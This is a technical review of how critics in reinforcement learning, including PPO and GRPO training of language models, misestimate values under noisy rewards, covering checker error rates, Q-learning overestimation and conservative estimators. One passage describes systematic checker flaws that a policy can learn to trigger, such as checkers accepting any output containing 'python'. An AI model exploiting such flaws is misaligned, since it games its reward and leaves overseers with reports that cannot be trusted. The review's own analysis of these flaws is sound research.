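# Conservative and optimistic value estimation under noisy rewards

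## Values, return distributions and noisy rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, learns the result only when the game ends. Many methods therefore train a second model, the critic, to predict the reward still to come, and evaluate each action against that prediction. When the rewards contain errors, so do the predictions. Some researchers deliberately bias the critic's predictions downward, which is called conservative or pessimistic estimation, while others bias them upward, which is called optimistic estimation. The theory developed around games and simulated robots. Large-scale use on language models began in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues recount in their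 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

### From states to policy updates

Suppose a language model writes a solution to a maths problem. A checker then compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. An episode is one complete solution. Adding a token to the text involves no chance, so all the randomness in the text comes from the model's sampling.

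The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. Many tasks discount it, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Language-model training usually sets γ = 1, so when the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the return equals that reward. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the current policy continues from there. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) points out that with such a reward, the value is the probability that a continuation of the text so far ends in an answer the checker accepts.

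The critic estimates these values because their exact values are unknown. It is usually trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the observed return, and predicting the mean return minimises this loss. Every partial text within an accepted solution has the same target, 1, even if the model made a mistake halfway and recovered. The critic can learn which partial texts are promising only by averaging over many solutions.

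The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In text generation, it equals the value V after the token minus V before it. Wang and colleagues give an example of a solution that correctly states that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, followed by the false claim that x = 0 is the only root. They sampled many continuations from before and after the claim and estimated that it lowered the chance of success by 0.992, whereas the trained critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

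Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into learning. They move the policy's parameters θ in the direction

g = E[ Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t and Âₜ is its estimated advantage. A positive Âₜ makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The simplest estimate of the advantage is the return minus a baseline. If the baseline is the value at the start of a problem, say 0.3, an accepted solution gets +0.7 and a rejected one gets −0.3. Without a baseline, they would get 1 and 0. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action or on anything after it. A good baseline reduces variance, the scatter of the update from one sample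 to the next.

Their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), lets the critic do more than supply a baseline. It starts from the one-step prediction error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which compares the critic's prediction at one step with the reward rₜ plus its own prediction a step later. It then adds up the errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. Suppose a solution has three steps. The critic predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the checker rejects the answer, so the return is 0. With γ = 1, the errors are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. At λ = 0, the first step gets an advantage of +0.3, which depends only on the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the errors sum to −0.3, the return minus the starting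 prediction. At λ = 0.5, the first step gets +0.05.

So the same step can be reinforced or discouraged depending on λ. Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an update that is correct on average however inaccurate the critic is, but the update has high variance. A smaller λ reduces the variance but lets the critic's errors bias the update. Bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate, carries a similar risk, since an error in one prediction becomes part of the target for the next. Researchers training language models strongly favour the observed return. Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, and *Start Classifying* (2026), another study of language-model critics, found that λ = 1 worked best in its setting.

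Two families of algorithm recur in the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic by squared error and commonly takes its advantages from GAE. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further on one batch of data does not improve the objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several solutions to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of ten solutions are accepted, every token of an accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.53 and every token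 of a rejected one gets about −0.65.

### Return distributions and quantiles

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) treats the return from a state as a random variable. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return, and the value is a single number, the mean of that distribution. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.3, the return is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The value is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, a return that no single attempt produces.

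The quantile at τ is the lowest value such that at least a share τ of returns lies at or below it. In the example, every quantile up to τ = 0.7 is 0 and every quantile above that is 1. Dabney and colleagues represent a distribution by a fixed number of equally weighted quantiles. Ten of them, at τ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, would here be seven zeros and three ones, and their average is again 0.3. Learning quantiles requires a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. Using squared errors in such a loss gives expectiles, which are related to quantiles.

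The lower and upper tails are the two ends of the return distribution, for example the bottom and top tenth of returns. They can be uninformative when the reward is 0 or 1. For any success probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the bottom tenth is all zeros and the top tenth is all ones, so a problem with success probability 0.3 has the same exact tails as one with 0.6. Tails are more informative when returns vary by degree, as reward model scores do.

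*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the usual design, in which the critic learns the whole return distribution but the policy update uses only its mean. Changing a tail of the distribution therefore affects the update only to the extent that it changes the mean.

### Errors in the reward

The discussion so far has taken the checker's verdict as given. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a right one. Write FP for the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and FN for the probability that it rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the pair in a single index,

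J = 1 − FP − FN,

which statisticians know as Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

The index J measures how much of the reward gap between right and wrong answers remains under noise. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap shrinks from 1 to J. Suppose FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, which makes J = 0.7. On the problem with success probability 0.3, the average observed reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. This is close to the true average of 0.3 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but the learning signal is 30% weaker. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and Rad and colleagues derive a gap of J divided by that standard deviation. In this example, noise reduces the gap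 from 2.18 to 1.51.

All this assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls such errors random noise, whose rates stay constant through training. Systematic errors depend on the problem and on what the model wrote. The paper's experiments used checkers that accepted any output containing "python", checkers that accepted answers close to the right one, and checkers that rejected right answers in a particular typesetting format. The error rates of such a checker can change during training, because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the errors. An FP of 1% measured at the start, and the J computed from it, are therefore poor guides to a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when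 the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Gupta and Joshi also collect measured error rates, which show how much the direction of error varies. In the table, J is calculated from the other two columns.

| Checker | FP | FN | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, on the MATH-500 problem set | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
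| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers over notation, for instance by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Learned reward models train on pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, so mistakes in the ranking carry over into the scores. Unit tests, the usual checker for computer programs, tend to accept wrong answers, since a faulty program passes if no test exercises the fault. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that a fuller test suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the fuller suite had also rejected correct programs.

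Some methods replace the answer key with a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If that answer is wrong, the checker accepts it and rejects every right answer, so FN is 1 and J is below 0 for that question, however good the labels are on average.

What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to track valid reasoning, but not an error if only the answer matters.

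### Chance outcomes and scarce data

A critic's prediction of the return from a state can be uncertain for two reasons, which O'Donoghue (2018) illustrates with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. Repeated flips reduce uncertainty about the probability of heads, but the outcome of each flip stays random. The uncertainty that shrinks with data is called epistemic, and the randomness that remains is called aleatoric.

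In the 0.3 problem, the variance of a single return is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 however many attempts the critic has seen, while the standard error of the estimated mean falls from about 0.145 after ten attempts to 0.0145 after a thousand. A return distribution describes only the variability of single returns. Dabney and colleagues say that their distribution is not designed to capture uncertainty in the value estimate. But the learned quantiles are themselves estimates from finite data, so the spread within a single model mixes the randomness of outcomes with the shortage of data. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates the two by training several models. Disagreement between models about the same quantile measures the shortage of data, and the spread across quantiles, after averaging over the models, measures the randomness of outcomes.

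An adjustment for scarce data should fade as data arrive. O'Donoghue argues that uncertainty from scarce data is the kind worth exploring, because trying the action again reduces it. An adjustment for random outcomes persists, which gives the agent a lasting preference for safe or risky actions and changes what it is optimising.

The critic cannot distinguish the checker's random errors from chance outcomes, since a wrongly rejected solution and a failed one both return 0. With more data, the estimate in the earlier example converges to 0.31 instead of the true value, 0.30. Correcting this requires knowing the error rates. Subtracting FP and dividing by J gives (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.3.

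### Low or high on purpose

A conservative estimate is one that the designer deliberately sets at or below the expected return, and an optimistic estimate is one deliberately set at or above it. Noise and the training procedure can also bias estimates by accident, and designers often use deliberate bias to offset this. For example, *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes truncated quantile critics, which discard the highest quantile estimates before averaging to offset critics' tendency to predict too high. Dropping the top two of the ten quantiles in the 0.3 example leaves seven zeros and a one, which lowers the estimate to 0.125. This is a large underestimate if the critic was accurate, but the same cut might bring the estimate close to the expected return if the critic had predicted far too high.

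Optimism is classically used for exploration. O'Donoghue describes a family of methods that choose actions by a likely upper bound on their value, so that actions with little data look attractive enough to try. Adding one standard error to the 0.3 estimate gives about 0.445 after ten attempts and 0.314 after a thousand, so the bonus nearly disappears once the agent has tried the action many times.

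The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions here. Schulman and colleagues call PPO's clipped objective "pessimistic" because it is a lower bound on an estimate of the policy's performance, but it does not lower the critic's predictions. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), who propose *DVPO*, a method for training language models under noisy rewards, call values "overly conservative" when a critic persistently predicts too low. Their remedy is a mean-shift penalty, a loss term that applies only when the predicted mean return is below the target mean. The penalty deliberately pushes the prediction up, but by itself only as far as the target. If false positives have inflated the target, the penalty pulls the prediction up to that inflated value.

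## How reward noise becomes overestimation or underestimation

Reward noise can bias value estimates even when its errors cancel on average, if an algorithm picks the highest of several noisy estimates and treats it as accurate. Estimates also become biased when the checker's errors do not cancel, or when the critic has not learned to distinguish between states. Picking the highest estimate is the best-known cause because it affects Q-learning, one of the oldest and most popular reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO's critic never does this, so the other two causes matter more for language models.

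### Picking the highest estimate

Q-learning estimates a value for each action. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The update uses the maximum because a good agent would take the best action next. But the agent has only estimates, and the highest one is often highest because its error is positive. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and noisy rewards make each estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages +0.5.

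Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, relates this overestimation bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overvalued the item. By Jensen's inequality, E[max Q] ≥ max E[Q]. More data reduces the estimation errors and therefore the bias.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove how large the bias must at least be in one special case. Take a state with m ≥ 2 actions that all have the same true value V. Suppose the errors in the m estimates sum to zero and their mean square is C > 0. Then

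maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

The errors can come from any source and need not be independent. For C = 1 and m = 10, the bound is 1/3, which the maximum reaches when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low. The bias is much larger with more ordinary errors, such as ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their mean square is also 1 on average, but the highest error averages about 1.54.

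The bound falls as the number of actions grows, because the positive error can be spread over more actions, but the typical bias rises. With 100 actions, the bound is about 0.1, while the highest of 100 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.5. With two actions, the bound is 1 and the normal average is only 0.56. The comparison is loose because the bound requires errors that sum to exactly zero, which independent errors rarely do.

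Overestimation is close to its worst when the actions have equal true values. If one action's true value exceeds the others by much more than the size of the errors, taking the maximum nearly always selects that action, and its error is as likely to be negative as positive.

Bootstrapping then carries the bias back to earlier states. Suppose the maximum adds 0.1 at every state and γ = 0.99. One step back, the target is 0.099 too high. Two steps back, the maximum adds another 0.1 to estimates that are already 0.099 too high, so after discounting the target is about 0.197 too high. As the chain gets longer, the excess approaches 9.9.

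In practice, overestimation differs between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. A uniform excess would do no harm because it would not change the ranking of actions. The exploration bonus described earlier makes actions attractive because the agent has little data on them, whereas these overestimates, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, appear only after an update, when the value seems known.

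They also show that reward noise is only one possible source of overestimation. In one demonstration, they fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact values at a few states, using a different set of states for each action. The maximum of the ten curves was still too high almost everywhere. They also found that DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, sometimes vastly overestimated values in Atari games, which were deterministic. In the two most extreme games they plotted, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

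### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. To update A, the agent picks the action with the highest value in A but uses B's value for that action. An upward error in A can still determine which action is picked, but B's error for that action is independent, so it does not bias the value upward.

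This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. B's estimate is right on average for whichever action A picks, but A sometimes picks an inferior action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and noise makes A choose the wrong one 20% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.8, although the best action is worth 1. Van Hasselt proves that the estimate is too low on average exactly when A has some chance of picking an inferior action. When all actions are equally good, the estimate is unbiased. The 2016 theorem assumes this case, which is the most favourable one for double Q-learning.

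With a lookup table and unlimited data, both sets of estimates converge to the correct values. Neural networks leave some error, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how underestimation can then sustain itself. In its example, the agent can stay in state 0 for a reward of 1.1 per step, or take a reward of 1 and move to state 1, which pays 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. When random errors between −1 and 1 are added to every estimate, the average update leaves the correct value of 110 unchanged, but it also leaves 100.16 and 101.16 unchanged.

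At 100.16, the agent values staying at 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving. The errors are large relative to that gap, so the agent chooses to stay only 62% of the time. A policy that stays 62% of the time is worth about 100.16, which matches the low estimate and keeps it there. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimisation, where learning can stall, though not permanently. They find the same problem in a variant that takes the lower of two critics' estimates.

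How much overestimation remains in practice depends on how separate the two estimates are. Double DQN, the 2016 paper's algorithm, trains one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimate, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it then collected in 57 Atari games. It still overestimated in all but one. They then trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, as in the original algorithm, but share most of one network. This version also overestimated, though less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. It scored higher than Double DQN in 47 games, and its aggregate score was 31% higher.

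Fully separating the two networks lowered the estimates further, often to the point of underestimation, and the agent's aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. In a test on 11 games, also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and hurt performance substantially. Separation also changes how well the networks learn, so these results do not isolate the effect of the bias. But they fit the observation in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024) that overestimation and underestimation can each help or hurt, depending on the environment.

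### Why PPO critics escape this bias

PPO's critic estimates the value of a state under the current policy, so its target does not take a maximum over actions. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan et al., 2026) writes the target as the GAE advantage plus the old critic's prediction. With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, this equals the observed reward. With a smaller λ, the target contains old predictions, but for states the policy actually reached, not for the best state it could have reached. The theorem about the maximum therefore does not apply, and remedies designed for Q-learning may correct a bias that a PPO critic does not have.

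Checker errors still affect the policy, since a false positive makes it more likely to repeat a wrong solution. But the next batch gets new verdicts, and if the errors are random, earlier ones do not carry over into the critic's new targets.

GRPO has a selection effect of its own, even with a perfect checker. If all the solutions in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. It learns only from mixed groups, which are not typical. Take a problem with success probability 0.05 and groups of eight. About a third of groups contain at least one success, and in those the average reward is about 0.149, three times the true value. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an accepted solution gets an advantage of 0.85 instead of 0.95. At a success probability of 0.95, the average in mixed groups is about 0.851, so an accepted solution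 gets 0.149 instead of 0.05. More generally, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in mixed groups, the method tends to underestimate advantages on hard problems and overestimate them on easy ones.

### When the checker's errors do not cancel

With a faulty checker, a critic converges to the average observed reward, which in the earlier example was 0.31 instead of 0.30. The error can be much larger. Let p be the true success probability from some state. Right answers come with probability p and earn 1 − FN on average, while wrong ones earn FP, so the average observed reward is

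p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)p = FP + J·p.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) derives the same formula with error rates that may differ from one problem to the next. Even a perfect critic with unlimited data learns FP + J·p instead of p. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, J is 0.7 and the critic learns the following values.

| True success probability | Value a perfect critic learns | Error |
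|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | +0.085 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.765 | −0.185 |

Reward noise raises the estimated success rate on nearly hopeless problems and lowers it on easy ones, because false positives occur only on wrong answers and false negatives only on right ones. The two effects balance when the true success rate p equals FP/(FP + FN), which is one third here.

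The balance point varies greatly between checkers. The rule-based checker in the earlier table had no false positives, so a critic trained on its verdicts would underestimate the success probability of every problem the model can solve at all. For the language-model judge in the same table, the balance point is about 0.67, and a critic would estimate 0.36 for a problem with a true success probability of 0.05.

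These values are correct for the reward that the policy receives, though not for the true reward. The error does limited damage because the constant FP cancels out of any difference between two values. Advantages therefore shrink by the factor J but keep the right sign as long as J is positive.

The formula assumes that error rates are the same across the states it compares, but the available measurements suggest they often differ. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker working without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. With those rates and an FP of 0.1 throughout, an easy problem at p = 0.95 gets a value of 0.949, almost exactly right, instead of the 0.765 in the table. A hard problem at p = 0.05 gets 0.12, which is still too high because there are few correct answers for the checker to reject.

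False positives can also become more common as the model improves. The same checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. On a problem the model can never solve, the value would rise by the same amount without any real progress. These rates were measured outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that a similar drift occurs during training with checkers that do use a reference answer.

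### Critics that cannot tell states apart

Suppose that two states have success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and a critic is trained on both equally often but cannot distinguish them. Predicting 0.5 for both then gives the lowest squared error, so the critic overestimates the bad state and underestimates the good one, even though every reward was correct. A critic that has partly learned the difference makes smaller errors in the same directions, because its estimates are still shrunk towards the average.

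Reward noise makes shrinkage more likely because it hides the differences the critic needs to learn. With J = 0.7, the critic needs about twice as many samples (1/J²) to tell two states apart with the same reliability.

In language models, this average seems to be mostly that of the individual problem or solution. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a policy, trained a PPO critic on its solutions to maths problems, and tested the critic at about 5,000 intermediate points in such solutions. They estimated the reference value at each point by averaging the rewards of 20 sampled continuations. On unseen data, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161. Predicting the average reward of 40 solutions to the same problem, regardless of the text so far, gave an error of 0.164. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around that average. Noise in the reference values contributes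 to both errors, since an average of 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 when the true value is 0.5, but it does not explain why the critic did barely better than a single average per problem.

Li and colleagues found the same flatness within solutions. Sampled values often jumped from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's predictions hardly changed. They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a small maze game whose true values they could calculate. The predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

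Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Every position in a solution has the same target R, so for predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The second part penalises any variation within the solution. The three-step solution from the previous section, with predictions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 and a final reward of 0, has a loss of 0.163. Predicting the mean, 0.367, at every step lowers the loss to 0.134, even if the original variation was accurate. Over many solutions, though, the true values still minimise the expected loss, because states with higher values lead to more successes. The penalty therefore cannot by itself explain a flat critic, but it matters when the critic has limited data or capacity. Neighbouring positions worsen the effect because they share nearly all their text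 and push the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this account. When they applied the loss at only three well-separated positions per solution, squared error within solutions fell by 36% at points 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

Making a critic larger may not reduce its error. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds per size. The error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds. They argue that some value functions need more step-by-step computation than a single pass through a network allows, and their critics that reasoned in text before giving a number did improve with size. Their theory covers specially constructed problems, so it shows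 that such a limit can exist but doesn't establish that ordinary maths problems run into it.

Shrinkage can also be useful when the unshrunk estimate is very noisy. Suppose a problem has a success probability of 0.3 and the average across all problems is 0.5. The average of four attempts has an expected squared error of 0.21/4 = 0.053. Moving it halfway towards 0.5 adds a bias of 0.1 but cuts the variance to a quarter, so the expected squared error falls to 0.023. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies this idea to the baseline in language-model training. Its baselines were closer to the true values, and the variance of the policy updates fell by between 11% and 67% in its comparisons. The amount of shrinkage decreases as the number of attempts per problem grows, whereas a critic that cannot tell states apart does not adjust in this way.

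Checker errors and shrinkage can add up. Suppose the average true success probability across problems is 0.5, and the checker has FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2. A problem with a true success probability of 0.95 has an average observed reward of 0.765, compared with 0.45 across all problems. A critic that captures only half of that difference predicts about 0.61. Sampling many continuations and scoring them with the same checker would reveal the gap between 0.61 and 0.765. Finding the remaining error, between 0.765 and 0.95, requires a more accurate checker.

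## Conservative and optimistic estimators built from several critics

Double Q-learning uses a second set of estimates to avoid the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum. With two or more estimates, a designer can also choose how conservative or optimistic the combined value is. The lowest estimate gives a conservative value, the average gives a neutral one, and the average plus a bonus for disagreement gives an optimistic one. The best choice depends partly on whether the agent can collect new data, but it varies widely between tasks even when the agent can.

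### From the lowest estimate to the highest

Suppose two critics estimate the value of the same action, and their errors are independent standard normal variables. Any two numbers satisfy

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The minimum of two critics' estimates equals their mean minus half the gap between them. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean is unbiased and the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the minimum is too low by about 0.56 on average. Subtracting a different multiple of the gap, or using more critics, changes how pessimistic the estimate is.

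| Rule for combining the critics | Average error |
|---|---|
| Higher of two | +0.56 |
| Mean of two | 0 |
| Lower of two | −0.56 |
| Mean of two, minus the whole gap | −1.13 |
| Lowest of five | −1.16 |
| Lowest of ten | −1.54 |

Critics that learn from the same data make similar errors, so taking the lowest or highest of their estimates shifts the value less. If two critics' errors are normally distributed with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the lower estimate is too low by only 0.18 standard deviations on average.

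The best-known algorithm that uses the minimum is TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). TD3 handles continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, where an algorithm cannot list every action and take the maximum. Instead it trains a policy network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly. The actor therefore drifts towards actions that the critic overrates. To counter this, TD3 trains two critics towards the shared target

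r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the actor's choice in the next state. The version for discrete actions is called clipped double Q-learning. Jiang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, point out that its estimate can never exceed the one from double Q-learning, which is already too low on average. They raise it again by restricting the choice of action. Only the K actions that one critic rates highest are eligible, the other critic picks among them, and the first critic supplies the value, subject to the usual cap. A smaller K gives a higher estimate.

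Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extend the minimum to N critics. Their target is

r + γ maxₐ′ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The minimum over critics lowers the estimate and the maximum over actions raises it. To see which effect wins, they assume that all M actions have the same true value and that the errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ. The average bias of the target is then γτ(1 − 2t), where

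t = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᴹ j/(j + 1/N).

With eight actions and γ = 1, using one critic is ordinary Q-learning and has a bias of +0.78τ. The bias falls to +0.40τ with two critics, +0.13τ with three, −0.06τ with four and −0.44τ with eight. With only two actions, two critics give a slight underestimate, −0.07τ. So the same number of critics can overestimate values in one task and underestimate them in another.

These figures hold τ fixed, which favors large N. If N critics share a fixed amount of data, each gets less of it and its errors grow by a factor of √N. Lan and colleagues show that N must then be at least 8 for the minimum to have a lower variance than a single critic trained on all the data. With eight actions, the bias disappears at a much smaller N. By their formula, eight critics would be roughly unbiased with about 160 actions.

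Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the mean allows finer control, because the multiple need not be a whole number. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranks candidate actions by the mean of two critics minus λ times the gap between them, so λ = ½ would reproduce the minimum. The method had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of three base algorithms and four simulated robot tasks. It also uses a third critic to check the chosen action's value and a rule that limits the size of each correction, so the results do not show how much the penalty contributed on its own.

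Zou and colleagues add a fixed minimum to their measure of uncertainty because an error that both critics share doesn't make them disagree. Noisy rewards produce this kind of error. With the faulty checker from the previous section, for example, every critic learns a value of 0.135 for a problem with a true success probability of 0.05. Because the critics agree, neither taking their minimum nor penalizing disagreement corrects the overestimate. Combining critics helps with noise that more data would average out and with the bias from selecting values that are too high by chance, but not with a checker that is wrong on average.

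### Fixed datasets and fresh interaction

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 attempts at action A, of which 500 succeeded, and four attempts at action B, of which three succeeded. The true success probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. An agent that compares averages picks B, because B's average is 0.75 and A's is 0.5, and it cannot discover the mistake from the dataset. A pessimistic agent that subtracts two standard errors from each average gets about 0.47 for A and 0.32 for B, so it picks A.

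An agent that can try B again will soon find the mistake. After ten more attempts with four successes, B's average is 7/14, or 0.5, and its apparent lead is gone. Those ten attempts produce about one fewer success than the better action would have. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If B were the better action but had failed in most of its first four attempts, an agent that always picks the highest estimate would stop trying it, so B's estimate would stay low.

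A short proof makes the contrast precise. Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of an action, and let Γ(a) be a margin that its error does not exceed. Write a* for the truly best action. If the agent picks the action a with the highest Q̂ − Γ, then

Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The pessimistic agent loses at most 2Γ(a*), so it does well whenever the data cover the best action, even if they cover the others poorly. By the same reasoning, an agent that picks the action with the highest Q̂ + Γ loses at most 2Γ(a), where a is the action it picked. This guarantee is weak on a fixed dataset, because the rule favours actions with wide margins. It improves when the agent can collect new data, because each time the agent picks an action, the resulting data narrow that action's margin.

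Pessimistic value iteration applies the same idea to problems with many steps. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) introduced the method, which computes values backwards from the end of the episode and subtracts a margin at every step. The paper proves that the resulting policy loses at most twice the sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes online from offline learning by coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit. An online agent creates its own coverage by interacting with the environment, while an offline agent has only the coverage in its dataset, and pessimism cannot make up for a lack of coverage where it matters.

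Good margins are hard to compute for neural networks. Conservative Q-learning, from a 2020 paper of that name by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, avoids them by adding a term to the critic's loss:

α × (average Q of actions the policy would choose − average Q of actions in the dataset).

Minimising this term lowers the values of actions that are likely under the policy but missing from the dataset, and raises the values of actions in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value with high probability. This method needs only one critic, and α sets the level of pessimism.

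Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani extend the penalty to return distributions in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their algorithm, CODAC, penalises the predicted quantiles of the return for actions outside the dataset. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the learned quantiles converge to lower bounds on the true ones. The estimate is then conservative whether a designer judges a policy by its mean return or by its lower tail.

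Many algorithms fall between the two settings. TD3 interacts with its environment, but it also stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Its actor can exploit an overrated action for many updates before new data correct the estimate, so pessimism is useful even when the agent keeps exploring.

### Varying the level of pessimism

Lan and colleagues built a small task to show that either overestimation or underestimation can help. The agent starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers eight actions, each with a reward of μ plus uniform noise between −1 and 1. Going left is better than going right only if μ is positive. Because B is the only noisy part of the task, overestimation makes B look better than it is.

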